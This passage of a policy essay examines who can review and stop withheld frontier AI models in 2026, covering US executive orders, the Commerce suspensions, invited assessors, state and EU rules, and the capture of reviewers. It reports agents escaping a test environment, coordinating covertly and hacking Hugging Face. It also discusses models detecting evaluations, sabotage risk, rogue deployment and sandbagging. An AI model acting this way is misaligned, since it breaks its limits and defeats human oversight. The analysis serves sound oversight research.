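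Her argument about leverage also helps explain why a veto is valuable. A service that cannot act without a board's permission needs the board, much as it needs an ally's airfields, so it cannot punish the board for an awkward question by cutting off contact.

### Remedies and their costs

Outside appointment, as with the amici in the US surveillance courts, makes it harder for a secret-holder to choose its own critic. But outsiders usually know less at the start, and the government may still control who gets a clearance. A judge could review a refused clearance or a failed taint check, but that would cause delay and require showing the file to one more person.

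Fixed terms help only if the law prevents early removal, as the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten showed. After *Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to protect the job of a watchdog inside the executive branch. It could place the watchdog in the legislative branch instead, but the Constitution limits how far Congress's agents can block executive action. Federal judges are harder to remove, which is an advantage of the surveillance court. Job security also protects a member who has already been captured, but a single nonrenewable term at least removes the incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment.

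A separate budget would address the British committee's main complaint. The committee wants its office to become a separate legal body, linked to Parliament through a new board, and expects this to require changing the Justice and Security Act. The office would need secure computers, storage and vetted staff, which are expensive for a small organisation. Somebody would still have to approve its spending, but the approver need not be a department that the committee investigates.

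Rotating members brings in people who have not yet absorbed the insiders' outlook, but it also removes expertise, as Congress's term limits have shown. If the staff stay while members rotate, the expertise remains, but new members depend on staff who may have spent decades in classified work. Staggering the terms would let experienced members teach new ones, though they would pass on their assumptions as well as their knowledge.

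Dissent reports require fewer resources. If a single member can publish reasons for disagreeing, the majority cannot present a disputed decision as unanimous. In the bird flu case, the minority's reasons were published. But members can use dissents for partisan advantage, and even a carefully written dissent may reveal part of a secret, so someone has to check it before publication.

If the secret-holder checks a report before publication, it can delete the criticism. The British committee limits this by marking each deletion with asterisks and making the head of an agency appear in person to defend a disputed one. The checks can be slow. The committee completed a report on Iran in November 2023, and the checks were still unfinished in March 2025, partly because of the general election. A right to dissent is also of little use if whoever appoints the members picks people who will all agree.

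## Who can see and stop a withheld AI system in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would hold back its latest model for six more weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stronger safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. The company also limited its employees' use of the model.

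Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model, and most people cannot try the model or see the evidence behind the decision. Another lab might look at similar evidence and release its model. Someone outside that lab would then need to know about the danger and have the power to act on it. In the United States in 2026, the outsiders who knew about such dangers were usually not the ones who had the power to act.

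### What the labs keep back

An unreleased model is both dangerous and valuable. Anyone who copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the lab's safeguards. A competitor with a copy would get for free a model the lab had spent heavily to build.

Test results vary more. In the earlier example of a lab whose model broke into a power grid's control system, the finding alone is at most what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and grid operators need to know it. The transcript is a data hazard because someone could follow the steps. The lab can often publish the finding and withhold the transcript, but it may prefer to withhold both if the result is embarrassing.

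Security weaknesses, such as flaws a model has found in other people's software or gaps in the lab's own protections, are hazardous until someone fixes them. Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. He told readers why the company was waiting without explaining how to get past the classifiers.

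Training methods are mostly commercial secrets. A cheaper way to train a model is valuable to a rival but doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. It could still help a careless developer build something dangerous, so a lab can describe almost any training secret as a safety matter.

The table applies the five questions about proxies to the main reviewers of such material.

| | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Outside assessor, such as METR | UK AI Security Institute | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
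|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it serve?** | The executive branch | The public, without a formal mandate | The British government | The state of California | The European Commission |
| **Who chose it?** | The President | The lab that invites it | The British government, with each lab's agreement | The state legislature | EU lawmakers |
| **What does it see?** | Models that labs submit, and any it can obtain itself | What the lab agrees to show | What the lab agrees to show | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Safety documents, largely unredacted |
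| **Whom may it talk to?** | Cleared officials, and labs "as appropriate" | The public, within its agreement with the lab | Government, labs and the public, within its agreements | Other officials; the public only in general terms | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| **What can it do?** | Decide that a model is "covered" | Advise and publish | Advise and publish | Pass on what it learns | Investigate, so that the Commission can fine a lab or restrict a model |

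The table leaves out the US Commerce Department, whose export control office took two models off the market in June.

### The NSA's benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

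The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

The NSA has the expertise for this work, but it also has a stake in the results, because it spies on foreign computer networks and a model that is good at hacking would help it do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, check the evaluations. However,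 several of these centres already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might be less willing to contradict the agency.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside it even if it could help someone make a pathogen or had learned to deceive its developers.

The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may not learn the results. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned that companies that stay outside the framework might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. A company that disputes its designation cannot rely on the order in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

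In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified the opposite risk, that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem.

### What happened when releases were delayed

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to stop two models that were already available. *Complaint* (2026), filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit seeking government records, gives the fullest account of the dates. On 12 June, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. According to the complaint, the bureau relied on an export control power that the government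 had never used to control access to an AI model.

Mythos 5 returned first to a small group of organisations the government called trusted partners. The bureau lifted its controls on both models on 30 June. The complaint is one side's case, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, gives a similar account, writing that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

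On 26 June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

There is no public sign that anyone ordered OpenAI to comply, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's most advanced models off the market in 90 minutes. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

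These episodes show that the government could delay a release, but not whether the delays made the models safer. Anthropic's 19-day suspension might have fixed a serious flaw or a trivial one. Test results from before and after would help settle this, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit, could have published them. CAISI evaluated frontier models before release and told the public about their capabilities. But *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the instruction came as concern was growing that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks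 or biological weapons.

The people who decided on Anthropic's own delay in November had the advantage of knowing the model well, but they could also end the delay whenever they liked. Amodei said the company might extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, though Anthropic itself would decide whether it had. He also suggested that Congress could give a federal AI standards centre the power to decide when a pause in training was warranted, which would take the decision away from companies like his.

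### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, but it would not reveal its contents. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told reporters that the framework's unclassified status did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

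The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. This let the companies under review read and influence rules meant to protect people who could do neither. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public could not judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework.

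Protect Democracy asked for the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It said it wanted only the unclassified rules and the names of participants, not the benchmark. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also called for publication.

The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full, according to the index that came with the refusal, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes.

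The index shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI labs which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework's date. They justified withholding these records partly by saying that the names came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that an organisation's best route to early access was to be a lab's customer already. The government identified only a draft executive order from May in response to the request for the framework's legal basis, and it withheld that too.

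The government cited the exemption for classified national security information as one of its grounds for keeping the framework secret. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified all or part of the document afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to do badly on them to avoid review. A column in Semafor argued that the government could not yet certify a model as safe, and that the real benefit of the review was advance notice of what was coming. Such notice would help with attack and defence, so the government would reasonably want to keep it private.

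Most critics of the framework accept part of this argument. Londoño (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker. But he thinks a review is meant to give people a second opinion on a lab's safety claims, which a secret review cannot do. A secret review also invites suspicion that approval depends on political connections.

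De Mooy points to a precedent in export controls. For decades the government published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew when the rules applied to them, but it kept its assessment methods classified. She wants similar clarity about which capabilities make a model "covered", how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal.

Publishing a deadline or an appeal procedure seems unlikely to help a hacker. Publishing the list of trusted partners, whose number De Mooy puts at roughly 100, is riskier because thieves could learn which companies have access to an unreleased model. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them.

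### Assessors who come by invitation

The best public account of a withheld model's behaviour in 2026 came partly from outsiders. In July, during internal tests, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report.

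This compares well with most of the proxies in courts and legislatures. The outsiders read the raw records, as the Senate's investigators did with the CIA's cables, but the public had their findings within about six weeks instead of seven years. But OpenAI chose the investigators and had already admitted the break-in. A lab whose model had misbehaved without anyone outside noticing would have less reason to invite investigators.

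The terms of METR's access have varied from lab to lab. In 2025 METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of the company's models sabotaging its work, and published its own review. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that year, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) and noted that its other published reports had not needed such approval. The disclosure let readers take OpenAI's possible influence into account, but they could not see what, if anything, the company had changed.

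METR relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please a lab, but METR still needs the lab to invite it back, much as members of Congress need officials to keep briefing them.

In November, Anthropic said it had gone further by embedding METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture in the company, with "employee-like access" to its models. Assessors who work inside a lab can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report, but they could also start to think like employees. Johnson does not report who pays the three organisations or whether Anthropic can edit what they publish.

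The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it, so it does not depend on labs for money. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements but cannot block their release. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to American models because of a document that few people outside the process can read.

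Brundage and colleagues proposed standards for this kind of work in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

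Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period and relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think the top two are feasible yet, so even an audit that met their near-term goal might miss a determined deception.

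Brundage and colleagues' standards for independence cover the terms on which a lab hires an auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop a company from narrowing the audit to avoid awkward subjects. Staff would have to wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want to explore ways of paying auditors that do not leave them dependent on the company they examine. Even with all these protections, an auditor would only report its findings, and somebody else would have to stop the release.

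### Redaction and confidential reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and the reasons for them in the published version, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years.

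The law applies the same redaction rule to commercial secrets and hazardous information, and the company makes the first decision about what to remove. If a lab removes two pages and says they concern cybersecurity, the pages could describe a method of attack or a safeguard that failed. No official has to read them before the lab publishes the rest, but the five-year rule preserves them for a later investigation.

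SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share them with other officials, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised summaries of incidents.

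A company's own summary is a weak basis for checking that company. The office also has no power to hold back a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The reports may matter more as evidence, since a company that played down a risk in writing would find it harder to claim later that nobody had known about it.

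Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They generally may not redact the reports unless national security law requires it. The public gets summaries at most, and companies can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and when companies cannot find a qualified evaluator.

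The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Office therefore comes closest, of the reviewers in the table, to having both access to the evidence and the power to stop a release, though only for the European market. American secrecy could limit what it sees. For example, if the NSA classified its assessment of a model, the developer might have to leave the results out of what it sends to Brussels.

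### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed Congress by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act differ in what a developer has to do before a release. The MONITOR Act would require approval for an advanced model, so a regulator could withhold permission until it finished its review. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, it might be hard for a company to predict a refusal or for a court to judge one.

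The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the outsiders Anthropic has embedded, except that the companies could not ask them to leave. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where labs release new models every few weeks or months.

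A fourth bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would build on the present system by replacing voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It would cover companies that decline to take part voluntarily, but would leave the review with an intelligence agency.

### Two warnings about encryption

In late November and early December 2026, the public received two sets of warnings about encryption, one with published evidence and one without.

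On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers that an internal Claude model wrote about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A computer program can check the proofs line by line, so nobody needed access to the unreleased model to confirm them.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the two main US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. The assessment is dated November, and the papers came out on the last day of that month, so the panel had probably seen them in advance. If so,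 it was briefly a cleared proxy, though any other cryptographer could soon check its work. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The other warning concerned encryption already in wide use. That same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster because of unpublished discoveries, though they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

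Outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished discoveries justify the hurry. Officials may have good reason to withhold them, since describing a weakness in current encryption could help thieves read bank or medical records before that encryption is replaced. Even the warning alone carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it where to look. Anthropic's papers were easier to publish because their attack did not break the standards that organisations were adopting. Openness worked for those papers, but that is not evidence that it would have been safe for the other discoveries.

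The officials' advice was useful even without the evidence behind it. Organisations already needed to replace their old encryption, so a bank that switches early because of a mistaken warning mainly loses some money and time. A secret finding that a new AI model was safe to release would require more trust, because the harm from acting on a mistaken finding would be hard to undo.

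## Do the lessons carry over to go/no-go bodies for AI?

A go/no-go body has to approve an activity before anyone may start it, as the Dutch board does for hacking and phone tapping. A similar body for AI would decide whether a lab could release a frontier model, and perhaps whether it could train the model or use it internally. Most people could not read the evidence, so they would have to take the decision on trust. The argument that they should do so has five premises:

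1. The decision depends partly on information that nobody can safely publish.
2. The lab or government that holds this information has a stake in the outcome.
3. A cleared outsider can test the information well enough.
4. The outsider will stay independent.
5. The public can tell whether the outsider is competent and independent.

People might need a proxy because publishing a secret can be dangerous and the secret's holder is self-interested, but neither reason shows that a proxy would do the job well. Someone can agree that a lab should not judge its own model and still doubt that anyone else could judge it better.

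### Why the secret-holder should not decide alone

Critics of AI secrecy often doubt that much of the withheld evidence is dangerous. The evaluator METR has read some of it. After seeing both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance. But after studying four labs the next year, it stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that nothing the labs had redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the report. If so, the public could have followed most of the reasoning without the secret parts.

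The premise holds despite this objection because it requires only that a few pages be too dangerous to publish. If a lab's model has broken into a power grid's control system, the transcript may be the best evidence of what the model can do, and a body that relied only on published material would have to ignore it. The objection better supports giving a reviewer who has read everything a say in what the lab withholds.

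According to *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, auditors need a model's weights to do good work, but each person with access makes a leak more likely. The essay suggests using secure reading rooms like those at intelligence agencies, where visitors hand over their phones at the door. Such rooms reduce the risk of theft, but they also slow the work and keep reviewers away from colleagues who might help them.

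The second premise is harder to dispute, although a lab has reasons to be careful. A disaster could ruin it, and on 30 November Anthropic chose to hold back its latest model for six more weeks. But a lab would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous release and would keep much of the profit from a successful one. It also has to guess what its competitors will do.

Governments have interests besides safety too. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce Department took the company's models off the market. The think tank accepts that the Commerce Department's action may have been legitimate, but worries that outsiders cannot tell, and that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a model before an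 election and deny it to the other. A government that holds the secrets and makes the decision therefore needs a check as much as a lab does.

### Can an outsider test the evidence?

METR's review of another Anthropic report is useful evidence on the third premise. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work, and it gave METR the unredacted report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised it was being tested.

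An outsider with good access could evidently find faults in a lab's reasoning. But METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A body that ruled before release would not have that evidence.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a more general objection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of enriched uranium, but tests of an AI system can reveal only that it has a dangerous ability and cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost calls it "adversarial opacity" when a system detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour. More disclosure does not solve that problem, because a reviewer who has the weights and the training records may still not know what the model will do in ordinary use. Rost offers these ideas as hypotheses, based on one person's ratings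 of six cases.

A reviewer can be useful without proving that a model is safe. Rost notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal workings. A body could also put the burden of proof on the lab, much as the Dutch board refused a hacking request that left out the technical risks. This works when the lab can supply the missing information. But nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works, so a body that required a full explanation would never approve one. It would have to say in advance how much uncertainty it would accept.

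Outside investigators also need enough time and a broad enough remit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research says the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. They produced a detailed account of that week, but the public still depends on OpenAI to learn what happened before and after.

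### Would the outsider stay independent?

METR has been unusually frank about the pressure reviewers face. For its 2026 study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and none could veto the public report. But each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of any of its secrets. METR also set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such choices.

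METR stands by its conclusions, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have disclosed all this. But the choices it describes resemble those of a congressional committee chair who softens an objection to keep receiving briefings. Although each choice may be reasonable, a reader cannot tell what their combined effect is.

A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure. In *Send them in*, Leicht argues that capture is a bigger problem while labs can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators could be more critical once the government required their presence. He concedes that evaluators who work among a lab's staff every day may still develop the same blind spots. A legal mandate would also make evaluators more dependent on the government, which has its own interests and can dismiss many of the people it appoints.

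### Could the public tell?

The fifth premise is the weakest, because special advocates and surveillance courts have operated for years without producing much evidence that an outsider could use to evaluate them.

METR has tried to make its own work easier to judge. It publishes a statement about whether redactions affected its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR also tried to mark each place where it relied on non-public evidence, so that readers can see where they are taking its word. But METR decides what counts as important, and it says the labs removed some interesting supporting details from the 2026 study without a specific note to readers.

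People without clearance can check a reviewer's secret judgments when those judgments have public consequences. Otherwise, each cleared reviewer would seem to need another to check them, in an endless chain. For example, a body that approved a model could publish its estimate of the chance that users would get past a particular safeguard within six months. Anyone could compare a year's worth of such estimates with what happened. This would work better for common failures than for catastrophes, which are too rare to give a reviewer a track record.

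### Where the comparison with courts is weakest

Courts mostly judge past acts. A hospital record can settle whether the man in the earlier example was in a flat on 14 March. No document can settle a release decision in this way, because the decision depends on what a model and its users will do later. The Dutch board is a closer comparison, because it has to predict whether an operation will be worthwhile. It limits the damage from bad predictions by giving permission for only three months at a time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly want audit findings to lapse when the model or its safeguards change enough to undermine them.

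The affected public also has no single interest. A man facing a curfew wants to avoid it, and his advocate knows which side to argue. A new model might help a hospital find treatments, help thieves attack the same hospital's computers and put some of its staff out of work. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* calls for independent evaluators who would consider privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security. One person would struggle to speak for all of these concerns. An advocate could take the more modest role of arguing against release, since the lab will argue for it, and leave the decider to weigh the two cases.

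When a company holds the secret, the state can order it to hand over documents, which is easier than getting one part of a government to expose another. But the company has legal rights of its own. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think US courts would probably let the government require approval before a release, but Congress would first have to pass a law authorising it.

A company can also keep using a model that it is not allowed to sell. A body that controlled only releases would not have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR studied the four labs and concluded that their internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would be hard to shut down. A British judge can rule on the use of a secret document before the trial begins, but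 some of the danger from an AI system may arise before a lab asks anyone for permission.

Expertise is scarcer too. An experienced judge can question an informant's motives without special training, but few people can judge whether a model is hiding an ability, and frontier labs want to hire them. Many already own shares in a lab. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under review but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They accept this rule, which is looser than the one for judges, because a stricter one might leave too few qualified people.

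Mistakes may also be harder to undo. A court can lift a curfew, although it cannot give back the months a person spent under it. If a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot retrieve all the copies. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot reverse an attack already carried out with the model. A body could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence before a lab publishes weights than before it offers limited access.

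Delay also harms people, though they are hard to identify. A hospital that waits six months for a better model may lose patients it would have saved, and a rival country may use the time to catch up. De Mooy adds that when the government shut down Anthropic's models, universities, health systems and banks that had built services on them had no warning and no defined way to regain access. Surveillance courts rarely face a similar problem, because few people outside an agency make plans that depend on whether its wiretaps are approved.

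### The double black box

Governments also use AI in secret, which makes oversight even harder. Users and even programmers often cannot tell how an AI system reached its recommendation. According to Deeks in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, when an agency uses such a system in a classified programme, outsiders cannot see the decision, and the officials who make it may not fully understand the system's advice.

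Suppose an intelligence agency's system searches drone footage and marks a man as a likely bomb-maker. A cleared member of Congress asks why. In a case without AI, an official could produce an informant's report, and the member could ask whether the informant had a grudge. In this case, the official may have only a score and a general account of how engineers trained the system. A security clearance lets the member see both, but neither explains why the system marked this man.

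Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, explains how this could weaken several checks at once. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it, and so may be unable to tell whether the data was collected illegally. Engineers gain influence because they decide which outcomes a system should favour. Deeks uses the term "double unaccountability" for the difficulty of finding out both which agency acted and who was responsible for an algorithm's mistake.

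Officials have misunderstood even simpler tools than AI. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance worked and described it wrongly to the surveillance court. The staff of a national commission on AI later interviewed many officials who readily admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the one for covert action, and suggests a joint committee with permanent expert staff. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert action is a distinct event that the President can report, but an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of small decisions, so Congress would have to specify which ones it wanted reported. Patel also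 thinks technology companies are unlikely to restrain the agencies, because the companies are pressing the government to adopt their products.

Overseers can still test a system that nobody can explain. They could run the drone system on old footage of people whose identities investigators later confirmed, and count its mistakes. This would show how much weight an official should give the system's marks, though not why it marked a particular man. The test footage would have to show places like those where the agency now uses the system.

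A go/no-go body for frontier models would probably miss much of the government's classified use of them. It might approve a model for public release without learning that an intelligence agency was using a modified version to choose targets. Either its authority would have to cover those uses, or another cleared body would have to review them.

### What capture does to an approval

A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

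Suppose labs submit 100 systems, of which 20 are unsafe. An independent reviewer stops 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. It approves 4 unsafe systems and 72 safe ones, so 5.3% of the systems it approves are unsafe. A captured reviewer approves all 100, so 20% of the systems it approves are unsafe, the same as with no review.

The public does not know whether its reviewer is captured. If the chance of capture is 50%, the expected number of approvals is 88 (halfway between 76 and 100), of which 12 are unsafe (halfway between 4 and 20). The chance that an approved system is unsafe is then 12/88, or 13.6%.

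In general, let *u* be the share of systems that are unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe systems that an independent reviewer stops, *f* the share of safe systems that it stops by mistake, and *c* the chance of capture. Then:

- Unsafe and approved: *A* = *u* × [(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) + *c*]
- Safe and approved: *B* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) + *c*]
- Chance that an approved system is unsafe: *A* / (*A* + *B*)

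The table keeps *u* at 20% and *f* at 10% and varies the other two.

| Unsafe systems stopped by an independent reviewer | Chance of capture | Chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 0% | 5.3% |
| **80%** | 25% | 9.8% |
| **80%** | 50% | 13.6% |
| **100%** | 50% | 11.6% |
| **60%** | 0% | 10.0% |

With these numbers, a mediocre reviewer that is certainly independent gives more assurance than a perfect one with a 50% chance of being captured. Cutting the chance of capture from 50% to 25% also helps more than making the reviewer perfect. A government with a limited budget might therefore gain more from protecting a reviewer's independence than from buying it better tests.

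In the model, an independent reviewer refuses about a quarter of the systems it sees and a captured one refuses none, so the public could watch for refusals as a sign of independence. Ten approvals in a row would raise the chance of capture from 50% to about 94%, and one refusal would rule it out. Real evidence would be much less clear, because an independent reviewer would also approve every system from careful labs, and a partly captured one might refuse a minor product to look tough.

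### Designing the body

A government could build several of the earlier findings into a new body.

Judges on the US surveillance court sometimes approved programmes after hearing only the government. An AI body should therefore have a separate advocate who reads the raw evidence and argues against release, so that the people who decide do not have to find every weakness themselves. The advocate should also be able to appeal an approval, so that not only the lab can appeal.

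British special advocates often learn what to ask only after the bar on contact applies. An AI body could invite questions from outsiders before its reviewers see anything secret, and keep accepting them afterwards. Suppose a lab says its model could not damage a water plant because operators would notice in time. A water engineer might ask whether the lab had considered plants that are unstaffed at night. A reviewer could then look for the answer in the file without telling the engineer what the file contains.

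The European Court of Human Rights held that general assertions did not give a detainee enough to answer. A public gist about an AI model also needs specifics. "The model passed our cyber tests" gives nobody anything to dispute. The body could instead publish that the model took over a copy of a common industrial controller in three of 20 attempts, and in none of 20 after the lab added a safeguard. Outsiders could then point out that 20 attempts are too few, or that most plants use a different controller. The body would have to leave out the method and, if the flaw still existed, perhaps the type of controller too.

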